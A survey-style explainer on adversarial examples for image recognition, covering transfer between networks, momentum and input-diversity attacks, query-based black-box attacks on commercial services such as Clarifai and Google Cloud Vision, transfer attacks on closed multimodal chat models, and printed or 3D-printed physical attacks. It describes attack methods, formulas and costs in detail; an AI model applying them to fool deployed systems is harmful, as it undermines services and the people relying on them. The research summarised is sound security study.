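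In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over between networks that share no training data. They split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained two networks on one half and a third network on the other. Digits altered to fool a network trained on one half caused errors 5% to 8% of the time in a network trained on the other, against 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. They then enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Error rates reached 22% to 50% across the halves, and 96% and 98% between the two networks trained on the same half.

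Larger perturbations and shared training data both helped attacks transfer. The paper includes no transfer figures for ImageNet, only a remark that first experiments with AlexNet gave reason to expect similar results.

### Five networks from the internet

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used five publicly released networks: three ResNets from Kaiming He at Microsoft, Berkeley's replica of GoogLeNet, and VGG-16 from Simonyan's page. They randomly chose 100 validation pictures that all five networks classified correctly, so each percentage point in their results is one picture.

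They measured distortion as Szegedy and colleagues had, but on a scale from 0 to 255. An L-infinity budget of 16 limits this distortion to at most 16.

Liu and colleagues attacked a single network by using Adam, an optimisation algorithm common in training, to lower the probability of the correct label. Their formula includes a penalty for distance from the original picture, but they set its weight to zero and controlled the distortion through the step size. With large steps, 100 rounds produced a distortion of about 23. The table gives the share of pictures that each network still classified correctly, so a low figure means the attack transferred well.

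| Source model | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 13% | 18% | 19% | 11% |
| ResNet-101 | 19% | 0% | 21% | 21% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 23% | 20% | 0% | 21% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | 22% | 17% | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% | 38% | 34% | 19% | 0% |

Accuracy on the other networks fell to between 5% and 39%. Sharing a design with the target helped surprisingly little. Pictures altered for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than pictures altered for either of the two larger ResNets. Pictures altered for GoogLeNet transferred least well, although GoogLeNet was itself one of the easiest networks to fool.

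Some of these errors come from the size of the change. Random noise with a distortion of 23.6 left the five networks between 67% and 86% accurate, so noise alone would explain errors on up to a third of the pictures. The rest depend on the direction of the perturbation, but that direction doesn't have to be found very carefully. A single step along the gradient, at the same distortion, left the other networks 7% to 25% accurate. When the perturbations were computed on GoogLeNet, the single step transferred better than the 100-round search.

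When a picture altered for VGG-16 fooled both networks in a pair, the two also gave it the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, even though there were 999 possible wrong labels.

Universal perturbations also transfer. Liu and colleagues point out that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this independently at the same time for networks trained on ImageNet, though only for non-targeted attacks.

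### Invisible changes stayed with their source

With much smaller steps, Liu and colleagues obtained perturbations with a distortion of only 1.2 to 1.6. These still fooled the source model on every picture, but the other four networks classified 84% to 100% of the perturbed pictures correctly.

No picture in these tests had both of the properties adversarial examples are famous for, being imperceptible and fooling networks the attacker has never touched. A distortion of 1.2 to 1.6, about what Szegedy and colleagues had needed on AlexNet, is too small for a viewer to notice. The perturbations that transferred were about fifteen times larger, which is more than the L-infinity budget of 16 chosen by Kurakin and colleagues allows. People can still recognise the object in such a picture, so it remains an adversarial example, but they can also see that the picture has been altered.

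Making a perturbation larger did not steadily improve transfer either. As Liu and colleagues moved one photograph further along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's answer switched between wrong and right several times. To fool ResNet-152 on every test picture with a single step computed on VGG-16, they had to allow distortions of up to about 81, nearly a third of the range from black to white.

### Attacking several networks at once

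Targeted attacks made with a single source network almost always failed on other networks. At a distortion of about 23, another network gave the chosen label for at most 4% of the pictures. Liu and colleagues had picked target labels far in meaning from the correct ones, so mistaking one terrier breed for another could not count as a success.

They reasoned that a picture which fools several networks is more likely to fool the next one too, and computed each perturbation on four networks together. For a targeted attack on picture x, they looked for an altered picture x* that solves

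minimise −ln(α₁·p₁ + α₂·p₂ + α₃·p₃ + α₄·p₄) + λ·d(x, x*)

- Each p is the probability that one of the four networks gives to the target label for x*.
- Each α is the weight of that network. The weights add up to 1, and here all four were equal, so the sum in brackets is the average probability of the target label.
- The negative logarithm gives the usual loss, computed here on the average.
- The last term is the distortion d multiplied by a constant λ. As before, λ was zero, and the step size determined how far the picture moved.

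The fifth network was left out of the computation and served as the black-box target. Because the loss depends on the average, it can be low even when one network gives the target label a low probability. If three networks give the label a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.1, the average is 0.7 and the loss is only 0.36. The results reflect this, as even the four networks in the ensemble gave the target label for between 63% and 99% of the pictures.

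The next table compares the ensemble's results on each held-out network with the best result from any single source. For targeted attacks, the single-source figures come from a control in which Liu and colleagues raised the distortion to about 31 to match the ensemble's.

| Held-out network | Still correct, best single source (distortion about 23) | Still correct, ensemble (about 17) | Gives target label, best single source (about 31) | Gives target label, ensemble (about 30) |
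|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19% | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 13% | 1% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% | 2% | 2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 19% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 5% | 5% | 1% | 11% |

The non-targeted ensemble attack was nearly perfect and needed smaller perturbations, though on GoogLeNet it only equalled what VGG-16 had achieved alone. For targeted attacks, the control shows that the improvement did not come from larger changes. It did come partly from family resemblance. When the held-out network was a ResNet, the ensemble still contained the other two, and the target label transferred 38% to 46% of the time. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no such relatives in the ensemble, and the rates were 24% and 11%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design should expect something closer to the lower figures. (Liu and colleagues also sent pictures from both kinds of attack to a commercial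 service, Clarifai, and fooled it with many of them.)

### Momentum

Repeating the gradient step makes white-box attacks far more effective than taking it once, but it made them transfer less well in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). Dong, Liao and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with an L-infinity budget of 16 and tested the resulting images on three other public networks, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. The one-step attack fooled these three networks 25% to 28% of the time. The ten-step attack fooled Inception v3 on every image, but the other three on only 16% to 23%.

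Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples rather than the general pattern. In their analogy, making an adversarial example is like training a model, with the source networks as the training data and transfer to other networks as the test. Each gradient step fits the perturbation more closely to quirks that only the source has.

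Their remedy was momentum, a standard technique from training. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

new g = μ · old g + gradient ÷ (sum of the gradient's absolute values)

next picture = current picture + α · sign(new g)

The division puts all gradients on the same scale, because their size varies a lot between steps. The constant μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Dong and colleagues found that transfer peaked at about μ = 1, where old gradients don't fade and g is the sum of all scaled gradients so far. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value are 3, −1 and −1 in successive steps. The plain attack raises the value once and then lowers it twice. With momentum at μ = 1, the total goes from 3 to 2 to 1, so it stays positive and the attack raises the value all three times.

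With this change, ten steps fooled the three other networks 36% to 49% of the time, about twice as often as the plain attack, and still fooled Inception v3 100% of the time.

Momentum also worked well with ensembles. Dong and colleagues attacked three of the four networks together, and the resulting images fooled the held-out fourth 70% to 88% of the time. They averaged the networks' raw scores instead of the probabilities that Liu and colleagues had averaged, which raised the success rate on every held-out network by about three to five points. With an ensemble of eight networks, they won the non-targeted attack contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, which tested every attack against every submitted defence. They also won the targeted contest, using a smaller ensemble.

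### Random resizing

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, started from the same diagnosis but borrowed a different remedy from network training, where people often resize or crop pictures at random to prevent overfitting. Before each gradient computation, their attack has a 50% chance of enlarging the current picture from 299 pixels across to a random size below 330, then padding it with black to 330 at a random position. Otherwise, it leaves the picture unchanged. The attack therefore favours changes that still work when the picture shifts slightly, and these were more likely to work on another network.

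The table gives success rates for attacks computed on ResNet-152 with an L-infinity budget of 15. The experiment used 5,000 pictures, and all the networks were downloaded.

| Attack | ResNet-152 (source) | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 75.2% | 34.4% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Plain repeated steps | 99.1% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 14.9% |
| Momentum | 99.0% | 50.1% | 44.1% | 42.2% |
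| Random resizing | 99.2% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 44.8% |
| Momentum and resizing | 99.2% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 74.8% |

The two remedies evidently address different weaknesses, because together they did much better than either alone. Attacks built on a single downloaded network now fooled three others on three pictures out of four, with much smaller perturbations than Liu and colleagues had used. Success still depended on the source network, and attacks built on Inception v3 with both remedies fooled the other networks only 48% to 64% of the time.

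Xie and colleagues also added resizing to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. Changes of that kind had failed to transfer in 2016. The attack is among the strongest when the attacker has the weights, but without resizing it transferred from Inception v3 only 5% to 6% of the time, one of the worst results of any method. Resizing raised the rate to between 11% and 17%.

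### What later tests confirm

Dozens of papers have since claimed to improve on these methods, and two large re-evaluations have checked the claims. *Delving into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tested more than a hundred attacks, most of them built on ResNet-50, on the same 1,000 pictures. The ranking of methods reported in 2017 and 2018 held. On VGG-16, plain repeated steps succeeded 36.5% of the time, a single step 54.6%, repeated steps with momentum 57.9%, and momentum with resizing 71.0%. But momentum's lead over a single step was only about three points, far less than Dong and colleagues had found with attacks built on Inception v3. Against the vision transformer ViT, the best of the four attacks succeeded only 27.5% of the time.

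Early attacks transferred poorly to transformers because of limits in the attacks rather than any protection from the transformer design. The newest methods have overcome that weakness. One called OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of the pictures and ViT on 90.6%.

Progress between 2018 and OPS was less steady than the papers suggest. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 23 attacks and found that random resizing beat all four of the similar methods they tested, most of which came later. The later methods had looked better because earlier comparisons averaged the gradient over many altered copies of the picture for those methods but used only one copy for resizing. In an attack from Inception v3 on ResNet-50, variance tuning, a later method, succeeded 68.6% of the time with 20 copies,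 while resizing succeeded 65.4% of the time with one copy and 76.5% with 20.

The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* is consistent with this if the resizing attack averages over several resized copies. That variant scores 68.1%, while a successor called Admix averages 56.6%. The original version of resizing averages 49.6%.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the transfer rate with momentum peaks within ten steps and can fall with more, so momentum delays the overfitting but doesn't prevent it. Dong and colleagues had stopped at ten steps. In targeted attacks from a single source network, the transfer rate with momentum stayed below 3%, consistent with what Liu and colleagues found in 2016.

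Momentum may transfer better partly because it changes the image more, since an attack that keeps pushing each value in the same direction uses more of its L-infinity budget. Dong and colleagues had mentioned this as a possible explanation. The image-quality scores that Zhao and colleagues report correspond to a distortion of about 15 for momentum and about 10 for plain repeated steps, although both had a budget of 16. Resizing also has a distortion of about 10, so its gain cannot come from larger changes. By most of Zhao and colleagues' measures, nearly all 23 attacks were easier to see than plain repeated steps, and the attacks that transferred best were generally among the most visible.

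In all these ImageNet experiments, the source and target networks were trained on the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied transfer between networks with different training data, even though the 2013 digit experiments had suggested that such transfer would be much harder.

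## Attacks on commercial image-recognition services

Companies that sell image recognition usually keep their models' weights and training images secret, and often the full list of labels too. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers attacked these services in two ways. Some computed adversarial examples on their own networks and relied on the examples transferring to the service. Others sent the service many images and used its answers to work out what to change.

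### Training an imitation of the target

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed that the attacker can submit inputs and see one label for each. The attacker trains a network, called a substitute model, to imitate the target, and has the substitute's weights.

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
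2. Choose a network design that suits the task.
3. Ask the target to label every input collected so far.
4. Train the substitute on those labels.
5. Make an altered copy of each input, add the copies to the collection and return to step 3.

The altered copies come from a formula much like the fast gradient sign method:

new input = x + λ · sign(gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x)

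Each copy moves in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output, with λ set to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The target's labels for these copies help locate its decision boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

The collection doubles in every round, so 100 inputs become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Copying only a random sample of the inputs in later rounds cut the 6,400 queries to 2,000. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on it and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

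The first commercial target was MetaMind, a company whose online service trained neural networks on customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and, 36 hours later, could query a classifier with 94.97% accuracy but could not see its design or weights. Starting from 150 other digits, they trained a substitute that reached only 81.2% accuracy. MetaMind's classifier nevertheless misclassified 84.24% of the digits they altered to fool the substitute. In a second run, they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Even though that substitute was only 67% accurate, the attack succeeded 78.72% of the time.

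They repeated the test on similar services from Amazon and Google, using two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression model. Logistic regression is much simpler and computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each label. The table gives the share of altered digits that each service misclassified.

| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
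|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (with sampling) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These high rates were achieved against easy targets. Each of the three companies' services trained its classifier on a small dataset that the attackers supplied, made up of grey 28-by-28-pixel images with ten labels. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. According to Amazon's documentation, its classifier was a logistic regression, a type of model with little resistance to adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, suspected that Google's was similarly simple but could not check. The experiments showed that an attacker can imitate a hidden model using only the labels it returns, but they did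 not cover the photo-recognition products that companies train on their own data.

### Downloaded networks against Clarifai

Clarifai sold an image-recognition service. Liu and colleagues did not know its training data or type of model, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They submitted 400 adversarial images that they had already computed on downloaded networks, without querying the service to train a substitute model. Half the images were targeted and half were non-targeted. In each half, 100 were computed on VGG-16 alone and 100 on an ensemble of four networks.

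Most of the non-targeted pictures fooled Clarifai. The table gives the results for the targeted ones.

| Source of the targeted pictures | Labels irrelevant to the true content | Labels close to the target |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Ensemble of four networks | 76% | 18% |

Clarifai returns several labels per picture, and few of them match an ImageNet category exactly. For a picture of rosehips with the target label "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, it returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple", among others. Liu and colleagues had to decide whether such labels were close to the target, so all four percentages rest on subjective judgement. They had judged Clarifai's labels for the 100 unaltered photographs in the same way and found them correct.

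Some of Clarifai's irrelevant labels may come from the size of the perturbations, as some of the downloaded networks' errors had. Size does not explain the 18% well, because random noise had never produced a chosen target label in those networks. The ensemble images carried information about the target label that affected a system trained separately, on data the attackers had never seen.

### Estimating the gradient from answers

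Transfer fails if the source and the target differ too much. An attacker who can query the target freely can avoid this problem by measuring the target's own gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this one pixel value at a time. They raised the value slightly, lowered it slightly, and compared the losses:

gradient for one value ≈ (loss with the value raised by h − loss with it lowered by h) ÷ 2h

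The loss here depends only on the network's output probabilities. If the loss is 2.0003 after raising an input value by 0.0001 and 2.0001 after lowering it by the same amount, the estimated slope is 0.0002 ÷ 0.0002, or 1.

Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values, so estimating the full gradient once would need 536,406 queries, two per value. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient for 128 values at a time and updated the image after each batch. They also computed the perturbation at 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the image, which left only 3,072 values to adjust.

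The non-targeted attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 pictures, using up to 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes per picture. Its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. For a targeted attack, Chen and colleagues picked one hard photograph, of a bagel, and took more than four hours to make the network label it a grand piano.

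The researchers ran these experiments on their own computer, not against a commercial service. The attack would have been difficult to use on one, partly because it needed so many queries. It also relied on changing pixel values by h = 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too small a change for an ordinary image file to store.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer queries because they changed all the pixel values at once. Their attack adds a pattern of random noise to the picture and queries the classifier for the probability of the target label, then subtracts the same pattern from the original picture and queries again. If adding the pattern gives the higher probability, the pattern points partly in the right direction. The attack averages many such patterns, each weighted by the difference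 between its two probabilities, to get a rough gradient. It then moves each pixel value a fixed step in the direction given by the gradient's sign, as the iterated white-box attack does.

They tested this on a pre-trained Inception v3 with random target labels and an L-infinity limit of about 13 brightness levels, then restricted what the attacker could see.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per picture |
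|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the second and third cases, the target label would not normally appear in the answer. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target, such as a dog, and gradually alters it to look more like the original picture while keeping "dog" as the answer. When the service returns no probabilities, the attack adds slight random noise to many copies of the picture and counts how often the answer is still "dog".

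At the time, Clarifai's filter for unsafe images cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, 11,550 queries would cost less than $30, and 2.7 million would cost about $6,500.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own data, unlike the digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues had fooled. The service returned scores for only some labels, and the scores were not probabilities. In the published example, the attack changed pixel values in a photograph of skiers by at most about 25 brightness levels. The service's first label was then "dog", with a score of 91%, though "snow" and "winter" still appeared further down the list. An earlier version of the work, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), described this as the first targeted attack on a commercially deployed system. That overlooks the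 18% of targeted attacks that had already worked on Clarifai, and the 2018 version claims only the first on Google Cloud Vision.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, independently developed an attack that needs only the top label. It starts from a picture that already gets a wrong label, which may be pure noise, and takes small random steps towards the original, rejecting any that restore the correct label. On ResNet-50 this took about 1.2 million queries per picture, but the final perturbations were about as small as those from the best white-box attacks.

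Brendel and colleagues then attacked two Clarifai models, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, and published five examples for each. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most perturbations had a distortion of roughly 8 to 25 brightness levels, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

### What released weights save an attacker

The table compares what each design asks of the target and how far its inventors tested it commercially.

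| Attack | What the target must reveal | Queries | Commercial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute model (Papernot and colleagues) | Labels | 800 to 6,400 in total | Three classifiers trained on uploaded digits |
| Transfer from downloaded networks (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing in advance | None before the final test | 400 pictures at Clarifai |
| One pixel value at a time (Chen and colleagues) | Probabilities | Up to 384,000 per picture, non-targeted | None |
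| Random noise patterns (Ilyas and colleagues) | Probabilities, or labels at greater cost | 11,550 to 2.7 million per picture | A photograph at Google Cloud Vision |
| Random steps (Brendel and colleagues) | Labels | About 1.2 million per picture | Ten published examples at Clarifai |

A downloaded network is in effect a substitute that someone else has already trained. This matters most for photographs, because training a substitute by querying a network as large as Inception v3 is impractical, according to Chen and colleagues. With released weights, the attacker can generate any number of adversarial pictures without paying for queries, and the provider has no unusual traffic to notice. But the attacker doesn't know in advance which pictures will fool the service. Query-based attacks are more reliable because they test every step on the target.

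Ilyas and colleagues contrasted their success rates of 94% and 99% with the 18% that Liu and colleagues achieved, but the comparison is uneven. The higher figures come from attacks on a downloaded Inception v3 with known labels, while the 18% comes from attacks on a commercial service. Even the query-based attacks depended on released weights for their evaluation, because testing 1,000 pictures with thousands of queries each costs much more on a company's service than on one's own computer.

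Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested more services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sending 36,000 adversarial pictures for each of two tasks to services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They concluded that transfer attacks do poorly on average but can succeed at a stable rate if the attacker chooses the attack's components well. Single-step attacks did better than iterated ones, as they had between downloaded networks, and no source design was consistently best. The nine attacks they used did not include momentum, random resizing or ensembles, so the poor average is weak evidence about the stronger methods available by 2018.

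Combining released weights with a few queries worked much better. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack using 20 source networks changed Google Cloud Vision's top label on 91% of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries per photograph and an L-infinity budget of 12. The attack was non-targeted, so any change of the top label counted, even to another label that fitted the picture.

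### Closed models that take pictures

Many people now give pictures to general-purpose chat models rather than to labelling services. These models produce sentences, so to test an attack, researchers typically choose a second, unrelated picture and measure how closely the model's description of the altered picture matches the second one.

By a strict version of this test, older transfer methods no longer work. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for four of them on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Newer methods do transfer. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000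 image pairs per model.

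## Printed, photographed and 3D-printed attacks

To fool a classifier through a camera, an attacker has to print the perturbation or build it into an object, and then has little control over the light, the viewpoint or the camera's processing.

### Photographs of printed pictures

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbations survive printing. They used the three attacks they had compared on Inception v3, without adapting them for the camera. They printed clean and altered pictures side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Software then used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and crop out the pictures. They tested each combination of attack and maximum perturbation size on 102 pictures.

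To measure the damage done by printing and photographing, they defined a destruction rate:

destruction rate = fooling pictures that get the correct label again once photographed ÷ all pictures that fooled the network as files

Both counts include only pictures whose clean version the network labels correctly. If 50 such pictures fool the network as files and it correctly labels photographs of 20 of them, the destruction rate is 40%. A low rate is good for the attacker. The table gives the results for randomly chosen pictures and an L-infinity budget of 16 brightness levels.

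| Attack | Accuracy, photos of clean pictures | Accuracy, altered files | Accuracy, photos of altered pictures | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterated | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterated, least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The most effective attack on digital files was the least effective on printed pictures. The one-step attack changes almost every pixel value by the full 16 levels, which leaves a coarse, strong pattern. Iterated attacks produce finer patterns whose effect depends on the exact values of many pixels together, and printing and photographing a picture blurs this detail. Kurakin and colleagues checked this by distorting 1,000 altered pictures in software. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary iterated examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression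 could undo 80% to 90% of the iterated ones.

They also tried printing only pictures that, as digital files, had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. This helped the one-step attack, whose destruction rate fell to 5.1%, but the rates for the two iterated attacks rose to 60.0% and 87.5%. The iterated attacks had apparently reached high confidence through adjustments too subtle to survive printing. Repeated steps had similarly hurt transfer between networks.

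The network misclassified nearly two-thirds of the photographed pictures altered by the one-step attack, but it also misclassified a fifth of the clean ones. Fainter perturbations had much less effect. With a budget of 2, the network correctly classified 54.5% of the photographed one-step pictures and 65.7% of the clean ones, and the least-likely-label attack made almost no difference to accuracy.

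Kurakin and colleagues knew the weights of the network in all these measurements. They also showed several printed pictures to a phone app that ran a different model. The app's labels changed from right to wrong, but Kurakin and colleagues did not measure how often.

### The objection from distance and angle

The printing test hardly varied the viewpoint because the software straightened every photo. A camera in a car approaching a road sign captures it from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the changing viewpoint would make the attack fail.

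Their target was YOLO, a detector, which finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each and labels it. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the photos to the sign and altered them with three standard attacks. The one-step and iterated attacks could change each pixel value by up to 51 brightness levels, about three times the largest limit that Kurakin and colleagues had used for their printed images. They then printed the signs and photographed the printouts from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered by the iterated attack. At 1.5 metres, the attack had no visible effect, as YOLO detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones.

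The result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence, because YOLO missed most of the clean signs too. When Lu and colleagues instead computed one-step perturbations on a traffic-sign classifier, the coarser pattern worked better from further away, so greater distance did not always weaken the attack.

They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. A car that took a majority vote over many frames would ignore such an error. Their evidence about angle came from one small experiment, in which YOLO labelled an altered sign a toilet from one angle at about 20 centimetres.

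Lu and colleagues conceded that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because much of it was directed at outputs unrelated to the stop sign. They left open whether anyone could build an example that works from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Expectation over transformation

About a week later, OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs*, in which Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Inception v3 classified an altered photograph of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". Athalye fixed this by including such changes when computing the perturbation.

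Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the method expectation over transformation. An ordinary targeted attack maximises the logarithm of the target label's probability for one fixed picture. Theirs maximises the average over many random transformations of it:

maximise the average over t of ln P(target label | t(x*)), subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, x* the altered one, and t a transformation, such as a rotation by a random angle. The attacker chooses the range from which t comes and then proceeds as follows:

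1. Draw a random batch of transformations and apply each to the current picture.
2. Run the network on every transformed copy and compute how the target's log-probability would change with each pixel value of the untransformed picture.
3. Average these gradients and move the picture in the direction of the average.
4. Cut back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat with a new batch.

Suppose raising one pixel value slightly changes the target's score by +3 at the original size but by −2 at each of three other sizes. An ordinary attack uses only the original size, so it raises the value. The new attack uses the average across all four sizes, which is (3 − 2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 4 = −0.75, so it lowers the value.

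Athalye and Sutskever tested the method on a cat photograph, with "oil filter" as the target label, a limit of about 13 brightness levels on the change to each pixel, and enlargements from one to five times. An ordinary iterated attack worked only at the original size, and an attack computed at five fixed sizes worked at those sizes but failed at others in between. Sampling sizes at random produced a picture that worked over the whole range. They also printed their pictures and filmed them with a phone from several angles and distances, and the classifier still gave the wrong label.

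### The turtle and the baseball

A later version of the paper, by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, extended the method to solid objects. The attacker cannot set the pixels of a photograph of an object but can choose its surface colours, so each random transformation renders a 3D model with those colours from a random angle and against a random background. For objects they planned to print, Athalye and colleagues also varied the lighting and shifted the colours at random, because 3D printers reproduce colours poorly.

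"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as "rifle" and a 3D-printed baseball designed to be classified as "espresso". Each was photographed 100 times by someone walking around it. The table shows how Inception v3 labelled the photographs.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
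| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

labsix's announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), claimed that the network labels the turtle a rifle from every viewpoint, a stronger claim than the 82% in the table supports. But many of the other labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

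These objects largely address the objection about angle, since the method allowed for any rotation. They address the objection about distance less well, because the simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, a much narrower range than a car covers as it approaches a sign. A wider range generally requires a larger perturbation, since the perturbation must survive more transformations. The method also gives no guarantee for conditions outside the range that the attacker chose.

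### A sticker that outshines the scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on faint changes altogether. Their attack replaces a small part of the scene with a printed patch, whose colours the attacker can choose freely. They used expectation over transformation again but averaged over photographs and positions as well:

maximise the average over x, t and l of ln P(target label | photograph x with the patch pasted in at position l after transformation t)

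Since the average covers many photographs, the patch does not depend on any one scene, so someone can compute it once and publish it for others to print. In the main demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After Brown and colleagues put the printed patch beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

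They trained that sticker on five ImageNet networks, including VGG-16, so the demonstration was a white-box attack. To test transfer, they trained another patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth by pasting it digitally into photographs, using 400 pictures at each patch size. It was far more effective than the control, a picture of a real toaster. They also showed a printed patch to a phone app whose model they had not used, and it had some effect, but only if it filled a large part of the picture.

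Brown and colleagues say the patch works because the classifier must give one label even to a scene with several objects. Training therefore teaches it to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real one. The patch resembles the fooling images of 2014, which classifiers labelled confidently even though they didn't look like anything. Kurakin and colleagues mention that Dileep George had already seen such images fool networks when photographed. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report a toaster and still find the banana. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) gives a similar explanation for the toaster patch, but also presents patches designed to attack detectors without covering the objects in the scene.

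A patch is easy to see, but many systems run without anyone checking their input images, and people who notice the patch may mistake it for art. Brown and colleagues disguised one patch as a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its effect.

### Eyeglasses and road signs

Two other well-known physical attacks mostly used different models and data. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, October 2016) attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. The attack can change the colours of the frames by any amount but leaves the rest of the face unchanged. A pair cost 22 cents to make, according to Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face Is a Special Pair* (2016).

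Sharif and colleagues also used released weights, starting from a published network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. They kept its first 37 layers and trained a new final layer on about 40 pictures per person. One of the resulting networks recognised ten people and the other 143, including the three authors who wore the glasses.

All three people who wore the glasses avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a randomly chosen person was less reliable. One wearer passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, but another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. Sharif and colleagues also used the glasses to impersonate people on Face++, a commercial service, but Nextgov notes that they pasted the glasses into photographs for that test instead of wearing them.

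Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked stop signs. Like Athalye and colleagues, they averaged over many views, but they combined simulated changes with real photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles. They used a mask to confine the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign, so it could be applied as stickers resembling graffiti. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

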